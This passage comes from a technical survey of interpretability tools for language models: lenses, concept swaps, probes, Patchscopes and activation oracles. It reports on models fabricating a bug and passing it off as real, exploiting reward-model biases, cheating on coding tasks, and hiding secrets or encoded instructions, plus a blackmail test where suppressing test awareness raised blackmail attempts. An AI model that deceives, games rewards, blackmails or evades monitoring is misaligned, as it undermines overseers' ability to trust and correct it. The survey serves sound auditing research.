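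These scores show that the concepts appear in the readouts, but not that a researcher would have noticed them. Gurnee and colleagues knew which word to look for and counted a success if it appeared at any of the layers they read. Someone without an expected answer would have to decide which tokens are meaningful in a separate list for every layer and position. For safety work, a readout like "spider" is therefore most useful as a hypothesis to test.

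### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested such hypotheses by exchanging two concepts inside the hidden state. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the lens's weight vectors for the concept the model has inferred and for a replacement. The steps are

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The two numbers in c say how much of each vector the state contains, and "swap" exchanges them. Everything in the state at right angles to both vectors stays the same. In the toy model, swapping "cat" with "dog" turns (2, 0.5, 3) into (0.5, 2, 3), which makes "dog" the most likely token and preserves the plural signal.

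In the spider prompt, swapping "spider" for "ant" at every token position changed the answer from 8 to 6. Later layers had to look up the number of legs for the new animal, so the swap did more than push the model to say "ant".

A test of planning in verse gave a similar result. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "the morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", as expected if the model chooses its words to lead up to a planned ending.

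Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap on 50 two-hop prompts, where the model must infer an unstated fact to reach the answer. They chose each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept and counted the swap as a success if the model's most likely output became the answer that fit the replacement.

| Model | Matching answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
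| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |

A random edit would almost never produce the one answer that fits the replacement, so even 54% is strong evidence that the models use something close to these directions. With only 50 prompts, the difference between Haiku and the larger models could be chance. The failures are harder to interpret, because the lens's direction may be only roughly right, or the model may also reach its answer in a way that does not use the intermediate concept.

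The swap could also succeed merely because the vector for "spider" overlaps with the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the vector for "6", so that exchanging the animals also exchanges the answers. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer directly at different depths. If the overlap were responsible, both swaps should work at the same layers. The concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth in Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

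Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to analyze ordinary probes. For 90 two-hop prompts, they built a difference-of-means probe for the unstated concept, using other prompts that imply it. They then split each probe's direction into the best approximation they could make by adding up 25 of the lens's token vectors with positive weights, and the remainder.

| Direction along which the concept was swapped | Matching answer ranked first |
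|---|---|
| The lens's own token vectors | 60% |
| The part of the probe built from token vectors | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest of the probe, with the concept's token part held at its original value | 6% |

The part built from token vectors accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the probe's variance but produced most of the effect. The last row shows that the rest worked mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back along the token directions. Most of what a probe reads can therefore lie along directions that contribute little to the answer, even when the model uses the probed concept.

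Swapping a concept that appears in a readout for another doesn't always change the model's answer to match. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one country, month, animal or number word for another across 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language. The swap produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for number words. The model may compute with small numbers in some other form, or its directions for them may not line up with the number tokens. Either way, seeing "21" in a readout is weaker evidence about how the model does arithmetic than seeing "France" is about how it recalls a capital.

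Barez and colleagues consider the logit and tuned lenses largely unhelpful for interventions. The comparison by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that they are useful, but less so than the Jacobian lens. On two-hop prompts, removing the direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much when the direction came from the Jacobian lens as when it came from the logit or tuned lens. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's direction also succeeded substantially more often.

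### What does the Jacobian lens measure?

J is defined as the average effect of a small change in the hidden state on the final-layer states, per unit of change. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call the lens causal and the tuned lens correlational. But the readout multiplies J by the whole hidden state, which is not a small change, so the readout needs further justification.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer one. They argue that J is approximately the best linear predictor of what the model's final-layer states will be, averaged over the current and later positions. Call that average y. The matrix W and constant c that minimise the expected value of ‖y − (Wh + c)‖² are

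W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

c* = E[y] − W* E[h]

where E is an average over hidden states and Cov is a covariance. Now suppose that y is a smooth function f of h, and that the hidden states have probability density p. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p:

E[∂f/∂h] = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ], where s(h) is the gradient of log p(h)

If the states follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting this gives

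E[∂f/∂h] = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹ = W*

A form of Stein's lemma, from 1981, implies that the average derivative and the least-squares slope are the same matrix when the states are Gaussian. The lens's top tokens would then be a kind of forecast of the coming text.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, since a few entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A one-dimensional example shows how far this can push the average derivative and the least-squares slope apart. Suppose the rest of the model cubes its input x, so the derivative is 3x². If x follows a standard Gaussian, the average derivative and the slope are both 3. Now let x be 1 or −1 in 99% of cases and 10 or −10 in the other 1%, with both signs equally likely. The average derivative is about 6, but the slope is about 51, because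 the rare large values dominate the fit.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge this bias and derive a formula for it. They report that in Qwen3-8B, both the bias and the error from fitting a straight line to a curved function shrink in layers closer to the output. The least-squares account is therefore most accurate in the late layers, where the three lenses nearly agree, and least accurate in the early layers, where the choice of lens matters more.

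The argument has two other gaps, even for Gaussian states. First, it treats the final-layer states as a function of one hidden state, when they also depend on the states of other tokens. If two tokens' states tend to rise together and only one affects the output, regression can give both a slope, even though the derivative with respect to the state that has no effect is zero. Gurnee and colleagues concede a similar point when they use Stein's lemma to motivate a related lens for longer words. Second, the best linear predictor includes a constant c*, which the Jacobian lens leaves out, and a constant can change which tokens rank highest.

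In Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, and it did worse than the logit lens through most of the layers. This result does not settle whether the account of the lens as a predictor is right, because that account concerns an average over all later positions and the test covered only the next token.

Ostrow and colleagues propose a different explanation, which does not require Gaussian states. For a direction v of length 1, they show that

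‖Jv‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

where a is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final-layer states. The factor ρ_τ is close to 1 if the effect points the same way at different later positions, and ρ_c is close to 1 if it points the same way in different contexts. The lens therefore favors directions whose effects are large, persistent and consistent. If a direction pushes the model toward a word in half of all contexts and equally hard away from it in the other half, its average effect is zero, although the model uses it every time.

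The equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds for any model. Ostrow and colleagues tested whether the lens's main directions stand out on all three measures in practice. In four open models, these directions were more consistent than random ones. The size of their effects was less distinctive. In Qwen3-14B, all but the first five had effects about as large as those of the directions along which hidden states vary most. Ostrow and colleagues also trained small transformers on sequences generated by three hidden variables. When the variables differed in how long they persisted, the lens's directions matched them in the predicted order in every training run. These results concern the matrix J as a whole, and each token's vector is a mixture of its main directions.

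Three alterations to the exact average derivative have improved the lens's readouts, which suggests that the exact average is not the source of the lens's success. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the derivatives. Keeping only the 20% of pairs with the largest derivatives raised the average number of places in Qwen3-8B where a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens from 18.7 to 22.1. Keeping only the top 1% lowered it to 16.5.

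*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes the derivatives used in the Jacobian lens. For example, it treats the divisor in each norm step as a constant, which keeps some errors from building up as the calculation works backward through the layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the altered lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the Jacobian lens. On 30 two-hop questions, removing the altered lens's direction for the intermediate concept lowered accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's direction in nearly all the models tested, though the altered lens's readouts were no better in the smallest models.

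The J++-lens is the third alteration. Petrowitsch and colleagues used lenses to decode the directions in which further training had changed a model's weights, looking for words that would reveal a planted behavior. The J++-lens ranked such words higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings and higher than the Jacobian lens did in 11. The average derivative thus seems to be a noisy estimate of the directions a model uses for its concepts, and altering it can improve the estimate.

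## What do token distributions miss or misstate?

A lens returns a ranked list of tokens for any hidden state, even when the state contains nothing that tokens can express. Some bad readings are obvious gibberish, but others are plausible words. Lenses also omit some information that the model uses and show some that it doesn't use.

### Wrong coordinates

The logit lens is less reliable at earlier layers, where it typically produces fragments such as "vah" in the Mars example. On some prompts it hardly works until the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein and, separately, a face drawn in text characters. The Jacobian lens showed a coherent series of concepts for both, while the logit lens gave mostly noise.

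The size of the problem varies between models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used a prompt that requires a model to keep track of a concept without naming it. One model described a boot hitting a sphere. At layer 42, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed punctuation fragments at about 0.001. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens showed the right word everywhere, though with low probability. The paper chose these readouts as characteristic examples, so they illustrate the difference between models but don't measure it.

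In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) fitted a correction at each layer that rescales and shifts each coordinate to bring the state closer to the last layer's. The correction reduced the average squared error by 24.9% in Mistral 7B, 10.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.8% in Gemma 2 9B. Nadaf concludes from the small reduction in Gemma that its states are already almost in the output's coordinates. That does not follow, because the correction treats each coordinate separately and so cannot undo a rotation, which mixes them.

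The Jacobian lens mainly helps in the middle layers. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the three lenses almost never agree on the top token, and none gives a meaningful readout. Either the model has not yet formed concepts it could name, or it has formed them in a way the lenses cannot read. For evidence that does not depend on a lens, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and tracked the resulting state through the layers. The state shifted gradually with the blend in early layers, but from about 38% of the model's depth it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

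Jacobian lens readouts become meaningful at about the same depth, so something in the model probably does change there. But earlier layers may still contain content that words can name. The altered Jacobian lens found "Japan" at layer 2 of another model, which suggests that the lens is part of the reason early readouts aren't meaningful.

### Skipping ahead to the answer

The tuned lens produces plausible words even in layers where the logit lens gives fragments, but those words often don't show how the model reached its answer. On a protein sequence, for example, it gave the next letter, and on a rhyming couplet it gave whitespace because a line break came next.

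On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward, but the model may not have reached that answer so early. The lens's training allows a simpler explanation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens detects what kind of token is coming and then gives the most likely token of that kind. An early state may indicate only that the answer is a color, and "red" is a good guess for a color. One could check this by asking about Neptune. If the lens also started with "red" and changed to "blue" later, the early readout would have been a guess.

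The obvious remedy is to use a lens that is not trained to match the output, and to keep the tuned lens for measuring how early the output becomes predictable. In some settings, however, the tuned lens can still reveal intermediate computation. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built a transformer whose individual units are meant to be readable. Projecting the units' outputs directly onto the vocabulary gave illegible results in the middle layers, but a tuned lens made the abstract computation behind a completion visible several layers earlier.

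In the last few layers, every lens shows the model's output. When Sonnet 4.5 was copying "crookedly" while concentrating on citrus fruits, the Jacobian lens switched in these layers from fruit to "edly", the rest of the word. Anyone looking for intermediate steps therefore has to exclude these layers. Gurnee and colleagues put the cutoff at about 92% of the model's depth, and they acknowledge that they chose it partly after the fact.

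### Concepts without a token

The Jacobian lens shows a concept whose name takes several tokens only in pieces, if at all. In Gurnee and colleagues' examples, "photosynthesis" appeared as "phot", "blackmail" as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader had to put together. They tested this on 126 multi-step questions whose unstated concepts had names of one to four tokens. The lens did well on one-token names, but its success fell sharply as names grew longer. Averaging the scores of a name's tokens did not help.

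Their remedy, the template lens, builds a vector for each of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before w would naturally come next. The researchers ran the model on these passages, averaged its states at the last position to get μ_w, and computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the states over the passages for all the words, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is a difference-of-means probe, adjusted for the directions in which states vary anyway. The template lens did about equally well on names of all lengths. Its vectors also worked in interventions: replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German.

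But the template lens brings back the fixed list of answers that open-vocabulary decoding was meant to avoid. It also takes a few hundred runs of the model per word, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer too early. Even when the model's next word was on the list, the template lens ranked it in the top ten at the last layer only 67% of the time.

Much of what a model represents may not correspond to any word or phrase. Gurnee and colleagues studied features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break hidden states down into a large set of recurring directions. They put each feature through the Jacobian lens and checked whether a few tokens stood out. Excluding features that mainly predict the next token, this happened for at most about 15% of features at any layer. The rest included a feature for the variable in a countdown loop and one for the first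 digit of a page range in a citation, and the top tokens for both were unrelated to what the features represented. The 15% is a rough figure because autoencoder features are an imperfect way to divide up a model's representations. In Oskin's model, 78% of the inputs to the feedforward units were clean detectors of something, but only about half decoded to a recognisable category of words. The concepts without names tended to be abstract.

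Readouts can also contain words for things that the model has no particular reason to represent. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list, its readout already included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of 80 related words, nearly all of the words appeared in the readout after the model had read only the first few. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tokens jointly represent the category. "Whale" in a readout may therefore mean only that the text is about sea animals.

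Token distributions also omit the relations between concepts. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected. This matters most when the words sound incriminating, because the same token can appear when a model is deceiving and when it has noticed a deception. For example, "fake" appeared both when Claude Opus 4.6 made up a software bug and prepared to report it as real, and when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that someone else had fabricated.

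When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a concept, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for its base model. They tentatively interpret this as the model registering its failure to comply, but note that the word may be a response to the instruction itself. Decoders that write phrases can express what a word like this is responding to, but they can also invent the connection.

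### Used but not shown

Some text has line breaks at a roughly fixed width, and continuing it correctly requires some record of how long the current line is. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages with three different tasks, and it did all three correctly on nearly every trial. They looked for numbers among the top three tokens of the Jacobian lens readout. Then they swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties. For one passage, the results were:

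| Task | Number tokens in the readout | Answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line break in the right place | Same line break |
| Give the character count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The other passages showed the same pattern. Someone who saw only the first task's readouts would have concluded that the model was not tracking line length.

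The failed swap in the first task adds little evidence because almost no number tokens were active, so there was little to exchange. The correct line breaks are better evidence that the model had the information. The model may not have represented it as a count, since a record of the space left on the line would work as well. According to a derivation in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, the lens gives more weight to persistent and consistent effects, which may be why it missed this information. Line length changes with every token and matters mainly when the line is about to end.

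Similarly, when Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage set in the past, it used the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. Asking about a property can therefore make it appear in the readout, but the question also changes the hidden states, so the new readout shows what the model can represent when asked, not what it represented during the original task. Gurnee and colleagues warn that safety monitoring with the lens might entirely miss a harmful behavior that the model has practised enough.

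### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf tested whether a vector can control a model's behavior when the logit lens cannot find the answer. A function vector for a task, such as giving a word's antonym, is

v = average h on prompts with worked examples − average h on prompts without them

Adding a multiple of v to the hidden state can make the model do the task without any examples. Nadaf built these vectors for 12 tasks in six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. He counted steering as successful if more than 10% of the answers were correct, and the answer as decodable if, at the best layer, the logit lens had the right token in its top ten for more than 10% of the examples.

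| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens decodes the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens does not decode it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected to find decodable answers where steering failed, but that happened in only 3 of the 72 cases. In 10 cases, steering worked even though the lens could not decode the answer. He also says that steering did at least as well as the lens on every task in every model, but the 3 cases contradict this.

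The 10 cases are weaker evidence than they look. The lens was applied to runs without steering and scored only on the first token of the answer, while steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in several generated tokens. The most striking case is naming capitals with the base Llama model, where steering reached 88% and the lens peaked at 5.6%. That peak was at the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own output, so without steering the model rarely had the expected token among its ten most likely.

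Even with steering, the lens never got above 7.8% at any layer. If those layers included the last one, most of the correct answers must have started after the first token, or with a different token from the one Nadaf was looking for. This case may therefore be an artifact of the scoring.

Nadaf also trained a nonlinear probe on the same states, along with a control task with shuffled labels. The probe recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, so those states contained the information in a form the logit lens could not decode. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the probe ranked the right letter in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens.

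Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder he tried. Three of them involve naming an object's color. So few colors are common that a probe can put the right one in its top ten without any information about the object. The control probe did as well as the real one, so the test could not have detected the information in those three cases even if it was present. Nadaf's tuned lens could also have missed this information, because it was the limited correction that cannot undo a rotation.

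The function vectors themselves are better evidence, because some steered the model with over 90% accuracy even though the logit lens decoded them into fragments such as "deo" and "aber", with almost no correct answers among the top 50 tokens. Someone monitoring the model with the logit lens could easily have dismissed a vector that was controlling its behavior. Steering generally worked best in early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable, so a different lens might have revealed more.

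### Shown but not used

The opposite error is to assume that the model uses whatever appears in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each in a language that the text never names, and set four kinds of task. The name of the language appeared in the Jacobian lens readout about equally often in all four. They then swapped it for another language at the tokens of the question. With a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the answers were:

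| Kind of task | Question | Answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit report | What language is this? | Spanish | French |
| Flexible inference | Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Flexible inference | What is the word for "hello"? | Hola | Bonjour |
| Flexible inference | What was the currency before the euro? | Peseta | Franc |
| Continuation | Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
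| Anomaly detection | Does the passage switch languages? (It does) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the swap changed the answer almost every time for explicit report and flexible inference, but had little effect on the other two kinds of task. "Spanish" appeared in the readout each time, even though only some tasks depended on it. The swap left the states at the passage's tokens unchanged, so the model may have used those to continue in Spanish. The experiment shows that continuation did not depend on the language direction at the question's tokens, but not whether it depends on that direction elsewhere.

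A lens readout is therefore no better than a probe's score as evidence that a model uses the information. Probes could decode verb tense from models for which tense was useless, and a lens can show the name of a language that plays no part in the answer. The Jacobian lens relies on causal effects averaged over many other texts, so those effects may not hold for the text being examined.

A larger experiment suggests this is common. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was already likely to output. Most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed little, but the strongest version of the removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Much of what the lens shows on ordinary text is therefore unnecessary for predicting the next token, although it may matter for later ones.

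Even when the model uses a concept, the readout does not show what the model uses it for. In another experiment, 63 prompts hinted at a concept, for example at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. Removing the "France" direction between 38% and 54% of the model's depth hardly affected how well it named the country. But when the task was to name a different country, the model wrongly said "France" about five times as often. Removing the direction between 75% and 92% of the depth made "France" less likely in both tasks. The model apparently used the concept in the earlier layers to avoid saying the word and in the later layers to say it.

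### How many chances to find a fitting word?

Lens readouts give the reader a great deal to choose from. Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 layers. For a prompt of 40 tokens, with the top ten tokens shown at each layer and position, that makes

25 × 40 × 10 = 10,000 entries

Suppose a reader suspects deception and would accept any of 30 tokens, such as "fake", "trick" or "hidden", as confirmation. If a readout had about 10,000 entries drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about three would match, and the chance of at least one match would be 95%. In real readouts, neighboring entries often repeat the same token, which reduces the number of separate chances for a match, but the topic of the text can make some of the 30 tokens much more likely. The rate of false matches therefore has to be measured on comparable text.

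Single prompts can easily produce striking results with the logit lens. Lincroft and colleagues taught the method to 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research, and nine of the ten who finished the tutorial found something potentially interesting. One student gave the model the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" followed by "pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The high rank of "steward" could reflect a gender stereotype or just an association with aircraft. The student was unsure how to draw general conclusions from the result, and several participants wanted a way to test whether the model used what the lens showed.

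To study whether Sonnet 4.5 recognised a blackmail scenario as a test, Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 tokens, such as "fictional" and "simulation", from those that had already appeared in the readouts for the same six prompts. Finding these tokens there is therefore not independent evidence that the model recognised a test. Their evidence came from removing the tokens' directions, which reduced the share of responses that called the scenario a test from 71% to 3% and raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180. Removing an equal number of unrelated directions would show how much of this change was specific to the chosen words.

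Several precautions reduce the reader's freedom, and each deals with a different part of the problem:

- **Fixing the layer and position in advance** prevents a search through the grid. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the Jacobian lens to study uncertainty, reads every model at two-thirds of its depth in all its experiments.
- **Fixing the list of words** prevents the reader from deciding afterwards what counts as a match.
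- **Control words** show whether the chosen words stand out. For a later measure of test awareness, Gurnee and colleagues took the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered this score in all 11 sets of prompts, and the drop was statistically significant in eight.
- **A baseline model or prompt** shows how often the words appear when the suspected cause is absent. On 40 ordinary coding requests, a fixed list of deception words appeared often in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and hardly ever in a model without that training.

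These precautions do not help a reader who doesn't know what to look for. In another test, the model had a hidden aim of exploiting biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The tokens "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even for requests such as a banana bread recipe, and never in the baseline model's. But the researchers knew about the hidden aim when they chose those two words. The same readouts were full of "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and someone who didn't know about the aim could have overlooked "reward" and "bias".

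Researchers who use a fixed list also lose the main advantage of a lens, its ability to show concepts nobody thought to look for. They can keep that advantage by dividing their prompts into two sets. They can search the lens's output on the first set for unexpected words, then fix the words, layers, positions and cutoff before counting matches in the second set and in a baseline. They can then use an intervention to test whether the model uses what they found.

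## How is a hidden state decoded into sentences?

A sentence can express relations that a list of tokens leaves out. For example, "the search results look fake" would show what the token "fake" in a lens readout refers to.

Language models are good at writing about what they read, so researchers insert a hidden state into one where a word would normally go and have it write about that state. A state from the middle of a model is very unlike the vectors that normally appear at that point. Methods differ mainly in how much they train the writing model to handle this mismatch.

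### Patchscopes: no training

In the Eiffel Tower example, copying a hidden state into a run on another prompt changed the model's answer. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the same operation to read a hidden state. The researcher writes the second prompt so that its natural continuation describes the inserted state.

The state to be read, h, comes from layer ℓ and position i of a model running on a source prompt. The researcher then makes five choices: a target prompt, a position i* in it, a model to run on it, a layer ℓ* of that model, and a mapping f. During the run on the target prompt, she makes the replacement

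state at (i*, ℓ*) ← f(h)

and the model computes the remaining layers and generates text as usual. If the same model runs on both prompts, f can simply leave the state unchanged. To read a smaller model's states with a larger one, Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted a matrix and a constant vector that translate between the two.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues give an example with the source prompt "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…" and the target prompt "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?". The target prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, so the model should repeat whatever replaces the question mark. When they put the layer 4 state of "It" in that position, the model generated "Patchscopes". That word does not appear in the target prompt, so the state must have contained enough information to identify what "It" refers to.

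The logit lens is a special case, in which the target prompt is the source prompt, the target layer is the last one and f changes nothing. The repetition prompt instead lets the model's later layers process the state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how well each method recovers the model's next token from an earlier layer. In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, the repetition prompt beat both the logit lens and a tuned lens from layer 10 onward. None of the methods worked well before that. However, they fitted their tuned lens to the final hidden state by linear regression. The usual tuned lens is fitted to the output distribution and might have done better.

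A different target prompt produces whole descriptions. It lists a few subjects with short definitions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ends with a placeholder. Ghandeharioun and colleagues replaced the placeholder's state with the state of "Wales" from "Diana, Princess of Wales", taken from successive layers of Vicuna 13B:

| Layer | Start of the generated description |
|---|---|
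| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by female sovereigns |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales (1961–1997) |

The descriptions show the model combining the last word of the name with words further back, one layer at a time. A probe could show this only if someone had listed the intermediate stages as labels. However, some of the information in the descriptions may not come from the state. At layer 1, the state may identify only the word "Wales", and the later layers may supply the fact that Wales is a country. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the patch can add information.

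Across 400 names, the descriptions grew more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly less similar. The decline may be a side effect of the method, because a patch at layer 8, for example, leaves the placeholder's original states in layers 1 to 7, where later tokens can still attend to them.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a close relative at about the same time. Their target prompt asks the model to summarise a message, and the hidden state takes the place of the message. One problem they noticed is that the model tends to keep writing after it has used up what the state contains. A state that holds only "Mount Everest" might yield "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". They therefore score each generated token:

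relevancy = p(token | text so far, state inserted) − p(token | text so far, state not inserted)

Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.9 with the state and 0.1 without it. Its relevancy is the difference, 0.8. If, after the words "Mount Everest is a popular", "tourist" has a probability of 0.60 with the state and 0.55 without it, its relevancy is only 0.05. A low score doesn't prove that the state lacks the information, because the earlier words may already have made the token likely.

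### LatentQA: training on questions about states

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026, first released in 2024) argue in *LatentQA* that untrained methods are often brittle because hidden states don't match the vectors a model normally receives as input. They therefore fine-tune the decoder, the model that writes the sentences, on questions about hidden states with known answers.

Nobody can label a hidden state by looking at it, so Pan and colleagues control what goes into it. They put an instruction before an ordinary question, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", and save the model's hidden states. Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, writes questions and answers about the resulting behavior, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives the states and the question, and training minimises

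−Σ log p(next answer token | states, question, answer so far)

The task would be too easy if the decoder received the states at the word "pirate" in the instruction, because it could learn to read off that word. For part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore supply only the states for "What color is the sky?". Those states contain only as much of the instruction as attention has carried forward.

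The training set has 16,732 examples: 4,670 about goals the model was told to pursue, 3,359 about personas and 8,703 about facts supplied in the prompt. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reading states at layer 15 and inserting them at the decoder's layer 0 worked best. Inserting them at layer 0 leaves the decoder as many layers as possible to process them.

In one test, a hidden instruction told the model to pretend to be a famous person or fictional character. The LatentQA decoder received only the states at the user's messages, while GPT-4 received the whole conversation, including the model's replies, but not the instruction. With 25 scientists as the possible personas, the decoder identified the right one 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did. With a more varied list, its lead was only 2.7 points. The model had computed its states from an instruction that GPT-4 was not given, so this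 result mainly shows that the persona can be read from the states. The decoder also beat SelfIE by at least 76 points on both lists, which is better evidence that training helps, because both methods read hidden states.

### Activation oracles: more varied training

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, asked whether a decoder trained on simple questions could answer very different ones. They trained it on about a million examples of three kinds:

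- 600,000 examples of context prediction, in which the decoder reads one or more states and writes the tokens that came before or after them in the text
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions built from seven existing datasets, on subjects such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true
- 64,000 examples from Pan and colleagues' data

Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply more training examples. With the total held at 400,000 examples, replacing some of the labelled questions with context prediction improved most results, and using the full million examples improved them further.

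Karvonen and colleagues also changed how the state enters the decoder. Replacing the placeholder's state, as Pan and colleagues do, made the vectors at those positions grow enormously during training. They add the new vector instead:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

Here h is the decoder's own state at the placeholder after its second layer, v is the state being read, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. If h is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, so reading v = (0, 0, 20) gives (3, 4, 5). Reading v = (0, 0, 2) gives the same result, so the decoder receives the state's direction but not its length.

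The main evaluation was four auditing tasks, in which the aim is to uncover a secret or undesirable behavior that a model has been fine-tuned to have. The oracles had trained only on states from the models before this fine-tuning.

- Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The researchers saved the states from a prompt demanding the word, then asked the oracle what it was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.
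- A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions that reached it in an encoded form, and would not reveal them. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method.
- Versions of Gemma 2 9B answered as if they knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. The oracle again did better than the earlier internal methods.
- Six models had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The oracle read the difference between a fine-tuned model's state and the original's on the same harmless prompt. An auditing agent that used its descriptions scored about 2 out of 5, level with the best earlier internal method. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the subject of the training, but not that the advice was harmful.

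Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the project, reports that the oracles were best or tied for best on three of the four tasks. The exception is the encoded instruction, which well-chosen prompts could elicit from the model without access to its internals.

A score of 21% on an open-ended guess is far above chance, but about four in five answers are still wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracle's answers don't indicate uncertainty, and that it often answers even when it has little information. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that single answers were right 46.6% of the time on a version of the secret-word task. When they took ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted words were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted word.

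A different problem with yes-or-no answers is that a wrong cutoff can hide information present in the oracle's scores. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, its accuracy was 50%, the same as chance, because it answered "no" by default. Yet its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. Some probing studies found the same problem in models' own answers.

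Bauer and colleagues suspect that Pan and colleagues' questions encourage vague answers and guesses, because they often ask for details that the states don't contain. To get better questions, they had a language model split a passage of the target model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The text of the first half shouldn't reveal the answer, but the hidden states plausibly could, since the model may already be working toward it. The new questions raised the chance-adjusted score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310. Reading several layers at once, training on text the model had written itself and inserting the states more strongly raised it to 0.435. The improved oracles still often invent details.

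### Natural language autoencoders: no question needed

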